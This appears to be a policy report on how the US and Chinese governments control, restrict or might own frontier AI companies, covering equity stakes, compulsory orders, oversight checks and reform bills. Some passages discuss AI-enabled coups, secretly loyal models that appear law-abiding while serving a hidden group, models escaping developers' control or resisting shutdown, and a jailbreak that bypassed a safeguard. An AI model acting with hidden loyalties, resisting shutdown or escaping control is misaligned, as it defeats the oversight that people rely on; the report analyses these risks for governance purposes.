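| Changing or withdrawing the system | Mostly developers; an export order led to one shutdown | Developers; the CAC can also order changes or suspend a public service |
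| Timing its release | Developers, after a formally voluntary review for the most capable models | Public services must register first; some exports of models must too |
| Choosing its users | Developers, sometimes with officials | Developers; the draft would restrict some transfers abroad but not hosted access |
| Inspecting it | Government testers, by agreement | The CAC, as a condition of registration |
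| Owning it | Private investors | Mostly private investors, with some state funds and small special stakes |

China's government has more legal power than the US government over public launches and inspection. US officials look mainly for dangerous abilities such as hacking, while Chinese registration focuses on the model's output. A Chinese chatbot could therefore pass a strict review without anyone thoroughly testing whether it can attack a power grid.

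China and the United States can both block foreign takeovers of their AI companies, and Zhou notes that the American review committee, CFIUS, has similar powers to the Chinese one. But Anthropic was able to challenge the Pentagon in two courts, winning in one, while Meta and Manus had no court in which to challenge China's order.

An Indonesian hospital using Fable 5 would have lost access overnight in June, whereas China's draft expressly leaves hosted access unrestricted. The hospital would therefore have a clearer written assurance from Beijing than from Washington. But the draft is not final, Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access only months earlier, and the commerce ministry plans to keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops.

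## Should governments own or build frontier AI themselves?

Private investors still own most of the AI companies that the American and Chinese governments have learned to direct. Some politicians and researchers want states to go further and own or build frontier AI. Their proposals range from public data centres to the takeover of whole companies, and would give governments very different amounts of control. The table lists the main types of proposal and the legal route for each in the United States.

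| Form | Legal route | Control rights the government would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing facilities | Ordinary budgets | Choice of who uses the machines, but no rights over private models that run on them |
| A government-built model | Ordinary budgets | All six, until it publishes the weights |
| A minority shareholding | A purchase, a gift or a tax paid in shares | Part of the ownership, and others only if the shares carry enough votes or a veto |
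| A compulsory order | The Defense Production Act | Priority as a customer, and possibly permitted uses |
| A merged national project | Contracts with the companies, or a new law | Permitted uses, release, users and inspection; ownership could stay private |
| An international project | A treaty | Whatever the members pool, divided by their voting rules |
| Full nationalisation | An act of Congress, with compensation | All six |

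### Public machines and public models

The main American public AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order in November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools in a single research platform. Several agencies contribute to the programme (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, July 2026). By October 2026 it had selected 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026).

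Genesis's machines and data are public, but it relies heavily on private AI. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies are giving its consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). A laboratory that builds its experiments around a donated model could end up in the same position as civilian agencies did when their $1 chatbot offers expired. Whether the programme takes money from other research is also disputed. Its head, Darío Gil, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

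Five billion dollars would not be enough to fund a rival to the leading companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 160 times as much, though the two sums cover different periods.

Switzerland has gone a step further and trained a public model. In September 2025, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, training code and documentation of its data. Outsiders can study how the developers made it, which they can't do with most open-weight models. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the Chinese model Kimi K3, and it never competed with the frontier models. Apertus is good evidence that a public team can train a useful model from scratch. It is unclear whether such a team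 could keep up with companies that replace their best model every few months, and no government has tried.

### Public shares in private companies

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Later that month, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported his argument that Americans would like AI better if they shared in its success. The White House did not say how much it wanted to own. Fortune (2026) noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly supported a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new savings accounts for children.

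Either plan would mainly produce income, as the government's 10 percent stake in Intel does. The government paid $8.9 billion for that stake, mostly with grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It did get the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, which protects its interest in Intel keeping them.

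A single share can give a government control over some of a company's decisions. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could let a government veto the sale of the company or the publication of a model's weights. Investors would still keep the profits.

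The companies have offered money but no veto over their decisions. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a July Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to US sovereign funds. Anthropic instead committed 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that it owns, and it would decide who benefits (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add 2 percentage points each time the company's value grows by half above a set baseline, so the fund could hold 9 percent if the value rose to 2.25 times the baseline.

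Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have votes as well as money. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, whose text he released on 18 June, would give the government half of each AI company through a one-time tax paid in stock. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. They would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Sanders said he was going further than Altman because people need "the ability to stand up and say no", CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported. The bill had no cosponsors in June.

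The fund would also pay out 5 percent of its value each year. On Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the companies paid no dividends, the commissioners would have to sell shares to raise the cash. Selling 5 percent of the holding every year would shrink it by 40 percent within a decade, and the public would lose the votes attached to those shares.

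The bill has practical problems too. It covers any company with AI revenue of at least $200 million a year, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that this includes a huge number of firms. Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other operations, according to Thomson Reuters. Google, which builds its Gemini models into its search engine and office software, could hardly do that in three months. Analysts also told The Center Square that the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and push AI work abroad. Sanders could redraft the threshold and the deadline, but companies would still have an incentive to move AI work abroad unless other countries taxed them in the same way.

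### Who owns Anthropic, and who controls it

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, after the largest share sale in history. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Buyers of the new shares got very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes these classes of stock:

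- **Class A**, the publicly traded shares, carries one vote each.
- **Class N**, mostly for business partners, has the same economic rights but normally no votes.
- **Class F** is a single share for a company that belongs to the seven founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no right to profits.
- **Class T** lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board. It also has no right to profits.
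- **Class E**, for employees other than the founders, carries votes only on a few matters.

This share structure weakens every proposal for a public stake. A government that owned all the Class A shares would have at most 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters, so the founders could outvote it. Sanders would have to override Anthropic's charter as well as tax its stock to get the veto he wants over the company.

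*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) examines whether Anthropic's ownership structure could make it less expensive for the government to take control. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". Taking 51 percent of an ordinary company worth $1.5 trillion would cost about $765 billion. To control Anthropic, the government would need only the founders' share and the trust's, which have no claim on profits. Porcaro thinks a court would value control at more than zero but perhaps at far less than the company's market price.

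The plan would face serious obstacles, as Porcaro admits. Shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, and no court has decided how much compensation the government would owe for a taking like this one. The president would probably also need Congress. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so without legislation. Still, Porcaro's argument shows that Anthropic's founders made the company easier for a state to capture by concentrating control to protect its mission from shareholders.

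Anthropic has warned investors about several forms of government action less drastic than ownership. In a prospectus seen by Reuters, the company cited the February ban on federal use, the Pentagon's designation and the June export order, and said similar measures could recur (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, Business Standard, 2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also expects its views on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in contracts or staff visas. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks.

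Investors read these warnings and still paid above the expected price range, as Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported. They may have thought a takeover unlikely, or expected profits large enough to justify the risk.

### Compulsory orders

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it ahead of other orders. Title III provides money for new production capacity. Title VII allows the government to demand information from industry, and President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 to make developers report on the training of their most powerful models. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953.

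In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to override Anthropic's two usage limits. Title I probably does not go that far. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not normally supply, or from a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms.

The government would reply that it wanted the same product. On classified networks the two limits were only contractual, so removing them would not have changed the model. This is a reasonable argument for overriding a clause, but it fails if the military wants a model with fewer refusals, because the developer would have to train a model it does not sell. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so no court has ruled on either point.

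Even a successful order would give the Pentagon less control than the threat suggested. The Pentagon would get priority over other customers and perhaps the right to decide how its own copies could be used. Anthropic would still decide what to train next, when to release it and who else could buy it.

### Two forecasts from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He imagined the leading laboratories and cloud companies joining a government-led venture more or less voluntarily, rather than officials confiscating them. Their relationship with the government would resemble Boeing's with the Pentagon, and their core researchers would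 move to a secure site.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke made a different forecast the same year in *Soft Nationalization*. They thought outright nationalisation was unlikely and expected the government to gain the control it wanted through a growing set of smaller measures, including oversight, security requirements and influence over management.

By December 2026, events looked more like the soft nationalisation Cheng and Katzke had forecast than like Aschenbrenner's prediction. The government had limited a launch, shut off two models and written its own terms of use, but the companies still competed with one another and owned what they made. But Cheng and Katzke's idea is hard to disprove, because almost any new rule can count as soft nationalisation. Aschenbrenner's forecast is easier to test because he gave a date, which has not yet passed.

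Control came before ownership partly because it costs less. The export order against Anthropic took one letter, while a controlling stake in an ordinary company of the same value would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Officials can withdraw a letter after 18 days, but a government that owned the company would be responsible for its staff, debts and mistakes.

Small measures let a government stop a release or exclude a customer, but unlike ownership, they give it little power to decide what a company builds. Officials who wanted a model designed mainly for vaccine research, for example, would have to pay for it or build it. The case for a public project therefore depends on whether a government could develop frontier AI better than private companies could under public rules. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examined much of this question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI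 Project?* (2024).

### Security

Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies protected their secrets no better than ordinary start-ups, and that only a government could stop Chinese intelligence agencies from obtaining model weights. A state can vet staff, guard buildings and share what it knows about foreign spies.

Forethought was unsure whether merging the projects would improve security. A single project would give attackers fewer ways in, but a successful thief would get everything. China might also try harder to steal from an official American programme than from several companies. Governments have lost dangerous software before. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and in 2017 attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals.

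Security is a strong reason for the government to be involved in frontier AI, but a fairly weak reason for it to own the companies. It could provide most of the protection Aschenbrenner wants while they remain private, by setting security standards, testing the companies' defences with its own hackers and paying for guarded data centres, as it does with weapons manufacturers.

### Racing

A company that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. A merged project would remove this pressure among its members and combine their chips. If three equal laboratories merged, the new project would immediately have three times the computing power of any one of them. A single laboratory that doubled its computing power every year would need 19 months to reach that level, and the merged project could use this lead to test its models carefully.

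A centralised American project could also use its lead to move faster, and foreign governments would have to guess whether it would. If China responded by merging three laboratories of its own, the relative advantage would disappear and both sides would have accelerated. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals might sabotage an openly declared American project rather than let it succeed. Forethought also thought that centralising could intensify the race with China even as it ended the race at home.

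The argument from racing depends on how a government would use its lead. The Pentagon's push in 2026 to adopt new models without delay doesn't suggest that the US government would use a lead to slow down. An international project that included China would address this problem directly, but its members would first have to trust one another's inspectors.

### Competence

A government that seized an AI company might lose the people who made it valuable. Governments pay much less than AI companies and hire slowly, and a federal laboratory could not match the share packages that Anthropic and OpenAI offer. A researcher who disliked working for the state could move to a competitor or, after a full merger of the country's AI companies, to another country.

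The government could have contractors employ the researchers for an AI project. The Department of Energy already owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them, using their own pay scales. Choosing which research to support would be harder than hiring. A company that backs the wrong method loses to its rivals, but officials can keep funding a failing method for years. A single government project would lack this pressure from rivals unless it included competing teams.

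### Concentration of power

Both sides of this debate fear that too few people will control AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with "oligarchs". A public project would at least answer to voters, Congress and the courts. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that people have demanded central control, and sometimes state ownership, in every major technological revolution.

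Forethought considered the risk of a project's leaders seizing power the most important factor in choosing between one frontier AI project and several, and tentatively found that it favors several. Whoever controls the only frontier project has no domestic rival with comparable AI. If each project's leaders had a 5 percent chance of trying to use it to seize power, the chance of at least one attempt would rise from 5 percent with one project to 18.5 percent with four independent projects. But if the other three could stop nine attempts in ten, the chance of a successful attempt would be about 2 percent. Four projects are safer in this example as long as rivals can stop at least roughly three-quarters of the attempts.

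Having four AI companies does not protect against a coup if a single government can give orders to all of them. It also offers little protection against a model that escapes its developers' control, because rivals might not be able to undo the harm. Someone who mainly fears such an accident may reasonably prefer one cautious project, but several projects should be the preference of anyone more worried about a coup.

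### The Manhattan Project, nuclear power and telephones

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during World War II, relied on private companies. The government owned the plants, but DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. A national AI project could also leave companies in charge of daily work.

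The comparison with the Manhattan Project is much weaker on money and customers. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion today, a sum only a state would have spent on an unproven weapon in 1942. Anthropic raised more than twice as much in one share sale. The bomb also had one buyer, while AI companies already serve hundreds of millions of people. A merged AI project would have to keep serving them or take away tools they rely on. Military control also failed to keep the Manhattan Project secret, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed its designs to the Soviet Union.

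Nuclear power moved from government to private control, the opposite direction from AI. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly, and Congress did not allow licensed private reactors until 1954. Inspectors could enforce those licences partly because uranium and plutonium are scarce and countable. AI chips are also somewhat scarce and countable, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. A more useful comparison is the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics argued that it neglected safety, so Congress split it up in 1974. A government that owned the leading AI project would face the same conflict when it judged whether its own model was safe to release.

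The closest American example of a takeover came in 1918, when Congress authorised the president to take control of the telephone and telegraph networks during the First World War. The Post Office took charge that August, while the telephone company AT&T kept running its lines. The government raised rates and returned the networks a year later. This shows that a state can take over a complicated service without replacing its staff. But a telephone exchange could keep working without new ideas from its engineers, while an AI company that lost its researchers would soon have an outdated product.

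Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines a model for an international AI project. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite system. Countries held shares and votes partly according to their investment and use, and an American company, Comsat, began with about 61 percent. This gave other countries a say while the United States kept the lead. The United States had a practical reason to share control, because an international call needs equipment and permission at both ends. American AI companies can sell to most of the world from data centres at home, so their government has much less to gain from sharing control.

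## What checks remain when a state both depends on AI companies and directs them?

In 2026 the US government was buying from the same companies whose models it was delaying, restricting and shutting off. An agency that relies on a supplier has a reason to treat it leniently, because a penalty could interrupt the agency's own work. The supplier also has a reason to do what officials ask when it needs their approval. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a theoretical paper on civilian control of AI, argues that AI raises a state's capacity but leaves its leaders dependent on AI providers.

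Some evidence suggests that a government's dependence on an AI company slows its punishment of that company. The February ban on Claude gave the military up to six months to phase it out, and Claude was reportedly still running inside Maven when the Iran war began the next day. The health department, HHS, went back to Claude in October. But in both cases the government imposed the ban first and dealt with its dependence afterwards. No agency is publicly known to have spared a supplier because it needed the supplier's model. Such a decision would leave few traces, so we can largely only infer how much dependence restrains the government.

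Suppliers' reluctance to refuse is better documented. Anthropic promised to work with the government on future releases, and the Commerce Department lifted its export order. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request while objecting in public. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had noticed how the government treated Anthropic before signing its own Pentagon contract and before limiting GPT-5.6. The order of events is public, but whether Anthropic's treatment influenced OpenAI is a guess. Anthropic is also a counterexample to this reluctance, since it refused the Pentagon's terms and then sued in two courts.

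The government also depends less on any one company than each company depends on the government. By May, eight companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so the Pentagon could do without any one of them, while an American developer has only one national government to satisfy. Mutual dependence does not protect third parties either. An agency and a developer can privately agree that the agency gets the uses it wants and the developer gets to release its model, without giving customers, competitors or people under surveillance a say.

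### Favouritism and retaliation

An official who has several powers over a company and no published standard to follow can punish the company without admitting it. The official can always give an innocent explanation for a slow review or an omission from a list of early users, and the company can't easily show that officials treated a competitor better.

The two courts that heard Anthropic's case disagreed about whether the Pentagon had retaliated against the company. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, had called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity was behind the June export order. His argument for reform doesn't depend on that suspicion, because he thinks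 even a valid security complaint should go through a fixed process.

There is less evidence of favouritism. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the secrecy would allow the government to give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats.

Private influence over policy is easier to document. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House called off Trump's signing of an order on frontier models on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony. That morning David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, had phoned the president with the industry's concern that voluntary review could become a licensing system. The draft allowed a 90-day review, while the order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. Nobody has shown that the call caused the change.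 The June export order also followed a private call, from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury Secretary. A small developer or a hospital would have found it much harder to reach the president or the Treasury Secretary that quickly.

### Rules that only insiders know

The secrecy goes beyond the unpublished August framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the threshold for review and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. The government also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

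Secret rules hurt small companies more than large ones. During a 30-day review, a large developer can keep selling its older models, but a start-up with one product and ten months of cash would use up a tenth of its money waiting. A published rule could impose the same delay, but the start-up could prepare by raising more money or designing its model to stay below the threshold. Few start-ups build models advanced enough to face review, so the direct harm is probably limited.

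### Hidden demands on what models say

Officials could also make their approval of a model depend on its political content. The Center for American Progress finds this "easy to imagine" but has no evidence that it has happened. It points to the administration's order against "woke AI". That order is public, and a secret demand would be harder to resist. A developer could change a model's training or hidden instructions so that it described an election or a war slightly differently to hundreds of millions of people, who would see only the answers. The undisclosed changes OpenAI made during its talks about GPT-5.6 may all have concerned hacking, but outsiders can't check.

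The law gives developers some protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with language models. But a developer that has given in to a demand is unlikely to sue over it, and its users would struggle to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court held that social media users and two states lacked standing because they had not shown a close enough link between official pressure and the removal of posts.

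Researchers could ask each new model the same thousand political questions and publish any sudden shifts in the answers. This might reveal a change, but not who asked for it. China's political controls on AI are far stricter, but Chinese companies and foreign observers can at least read many of the rules.

### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people take over a state without the help of many others. Today, coup leaders need soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse to help or warn someone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two restraints that exist because states rely on people for security. Members of the security forces can refuse an order, and a government that badly harms the communities they come from risks losing their support. Both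 restraints weaken if AI systems do the work of the security forces.

The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose each participant has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 1,000 people would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only 20 people, it would stay secret 82 percent of the time. These odds are only illustrative, since real conspirators influence one another, but they show why ordinary staff can be a strong safeguard even if few of them are brave.

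A small group could gain control of AI systems in several ways:

- **Open orders:** a leader already in power commands systems built to obey the chain of command. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this a "self-coup".
- **Secret loyalty:** someone trains a model to appear law-abiding while it serves a hidden group. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Davidson and his co-authors warn that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems.
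- **Exclusive access:** a company executive and a few trusted researchers use a powerful new model without restrictions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines this case.

The argument assumes armed forces and ministries that can function largely without people. The United States was not close to that in 2026, when Maven alone had more than 100,000 human users. A new regime would also need the public to obey it. Still, governments could write safeguards into contracts more easily now than after they have replaced their staff with AI.

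Existing contract rules protect the government from a company's insiders better than they protect against officials who misuse an AI system. NSPM-11's ban on disabling a deployed system without approval helps guard against insiders, but it also removes a way to stop such officials. A contract term that permits any lawful use gives little protection against these officials if their own lawyers decide what is lawful.

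Davidson and his co-authors recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and spreading access among several bodies. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Eight suppliers would offer little protection if one official could lock everyone else out of all the suppliers' systems.

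### When access becomes a security matter

In political science, securitisation is the process by which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and so win acceptance for measures outside ordinary politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Rules on who may buy a product would normally involve public comment, hearings and perhaps a lawsuit. When officials treat access to AI as a national security issue, they can decide it through a classified test and private meetings.

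*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) says that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. Some conservatives share this concern. An article in The Blaze asked how much technical judgment a republic should "outsource to its security bureaucracy".

Defenders of secrecy can reply that some threats require it. Publishing a working method for getting around a model's safeguards would let criminals use it, and public consultation is too slow when an attack is imminent. Talk of national security also doesn't always close off debate. Richards and Arrington, for example, treat advanced AI as a strategic asset but also argue for independent oversight.

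However, the need for secrecy usually fades once a developer has fixed a flaw, because the details are then much less useful to attackers. Anthropic published its account of the Fable 5 jailbreak within about three weeks of Amazon's warning, while the government has published no technical evidence. Officials can reasonably keep a finding secret while companies repair their systems, but they need a further reason to keep it secret for months afterwards.

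### How have the existing checks performed?

**Courts** have been the most effective check on lasting measures. Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's ban on Anthropic 27 days after he announced it, though a different court later upheld one of the Pentagon's designations. No court ruled on the export order, which lasted only 18 days, and OpenAI's agreement to hold back GPT-5.6 gave judges nothing to review. Courts can also restrain agencies' own use of AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* interprets one such ruling, the Learned Societies decision, as a warning to use language models only where accountable officials can properly review the results.

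**Congress** has passed no law on who may restrict a frontier model, though it has held dozens of hearings on AI, perhaps hundreds, since 2022, according to an essay from the Civitas Institute. The essay argues that Congress's failure to act does not entitle the president to fill the gap. Congress has been better at blocking proposals. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed pause on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*.

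**Inspectors general**, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, are in a weak position. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. No inspector general is publicly known to have reviewed the export order or the restrictions on GPT-5.6. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns more generally that the administration has weakened and politicised the agencies it now expects to test and oversee AI.

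**State laws** can force developers to disclose risks but can't control how the Pentagon uses a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft with California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models. In December 2025, Trump tried to discourage such laws with an executive order that created a task force to challenge them in court. The order also called for a federal law to override them, which the National Law Review took as an admission that only Congress could override state laws. Axios reported that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said he was not concerned because the order didn't apply to states directly.

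**Company governance** depends heavily on who runs the company. Anthropic's leaders accepted large losses to keep two limits on military use, while OpenAI's leaders accepted the Pentagon's terms. A board can support a refusal or approve a private bargain with officials. The board is a particularly weak safeguard if executives are misusing a model and control what the board learns about it.

**Employees** had their clearest success in 2018, when protests at Google led the company to leave Project Maven, though the project continued without it. Secrecy rules make similar protests harder for employees who work on classified systems. California's law on frontier models protects some staff who report catastrophic risks, but it can't permit them to reveal classified information.

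**The press** has been the fastest source of information. Reporters revealed the contents of the export letter, OpenAI's memo on customer approvals and much of the secret framework. But they relied heavily on anonymous sources, and the White House disputed important parts of their accounts. Unlike a court or a congressional committee, a newspaper can't demand the documents that would show who was right.

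### Five proposals for reform

Two bills with sponsors from both parties reached the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Neither has become law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose duties on developers and allow emergency orders. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored it with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists the bill as pending in committee. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and let the government order a shutdown.

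The other three proposals come from outside Congress. Rasser wants a new review agency, the Center for American Progress wants limits on any power to restrict models, and the Federation of American Scientists wants the existing review to include independent evidence.

| Proposal | Legal standard | Decision-maker | Time limit | Disclosure | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | A security finding that outsiders have validated | An independent agency | Emergency review in 72 hours; written decision within 30 days | Unclassified findings | Courts |
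| Center for American Progress | Left to Congress | The executive branch | "Temporary", with no set number of days | Mandatory | Courts, and possibly Congress |
| Federation of American Scientists | The classified cyber threshold, with outside assessment | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days, as now | Criteria for trusted partners | No new right in its two main recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | To Congress within 3 days; final orders published | Department hearing; court only after a final order |
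| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident that has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary | None | Report to Congress; notice to users | Reconsideration by the Secretary; D.C. Circuit |

The agency Rasser proposes would probably have kept Fable 5 on sale in June. If it had begun an emergency review when Amazon complained on 11 June, it would have had until 14 June to check the claim against tests it had already run. His plan matches the remedy to the danger, so a narrow jailbreak would require only a repair and monitoring. A more serious finding could justify temporary limits, but these would lapse if the agency missed its deadline for a written decision.

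The plan depends on capable staff. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has about 30 employees, and Rasser cites an estimate that it needs $84 million a year to do its job well. He would also make a 30-day review mandatory before release, which would give the government a formal power it now lacks. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept such a system if Congress authorised it and gave developers fair procedures.

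The Center for American Progress's safeguards would have required Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to disclose the basis for his order and let Anthropic challenge it in court, whichever law he cited. An override by Congress is less practical because, under the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress generally can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. It would be simpler to make every order expire after a few weeks unless Congress voted to extend it.

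**The Federation of American Scientists' plan** would have made more difference to GPT-5.6 than to the export order. With published criteria for trusted partners, a security firm could have worked out why it was not among the first 20 or so users. The plan would also have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's tests. These centres don't depend on developers' money, but the Pentagon would designate them, so Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon in June, might not have considered them neutral.

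**The FRONTIER Act** would have set a much higher bar for the June order. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Amazon's report would have been weak evidence of such a risk if, as Anthropic says, it revealed only minor, already known flaws. In most cases the Secretary must also give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. But Lutnick, as Secretary, would have made the decision himself, and a first, provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The bill also lets an order restrict particular "categories of persons", so he could still have singled out foreigners.

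The appeal process would have been too slow to help. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on 12 June, the day of the order, Lutnick would have had until 12 July to decide, almost two weeks after he lifted the controls. He would have had 14 days to answer a separate request to rescind the order. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, so an order that he withdrew or allowed to lapse might never reach a judge. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether a company could use that exception to argue that an official had used a valid law to punish its speech.

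The bill's best protection is a clause that makes these orders the only way federal officials, including the president, can limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export order issued on that ground would be unenforceable. But a Secretary could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as the danger of foreign military use, which is covered by one of the rules Lutnick cited. The bill would also weaken an existing check by blocking state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

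**The AI Kill Switch Act** would not have authorised the June order. It requires an incident outside structured testing, such as a model resisting shutdown, or unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Amazon's researchers had only shown that users could bypass a safeguard. But unlike the FRONTIER Act, this bill would not have stopped Lutnick from using export law. It is unclear how the bill would treat a model that escaped from a test and attacked real computers. Its shutdown orders have no expiry date, though a company could go to the D.C. Circuit without waiting for a final order.

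Neither bill would have prevented the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because that power concerns what the government buys. The FRONTIER Act might cover an informal request like the one to OpenAI, since it applies to any federal action that has the effect of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the developer would have to sue to enforce the Act, and a company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has little reason to do so.
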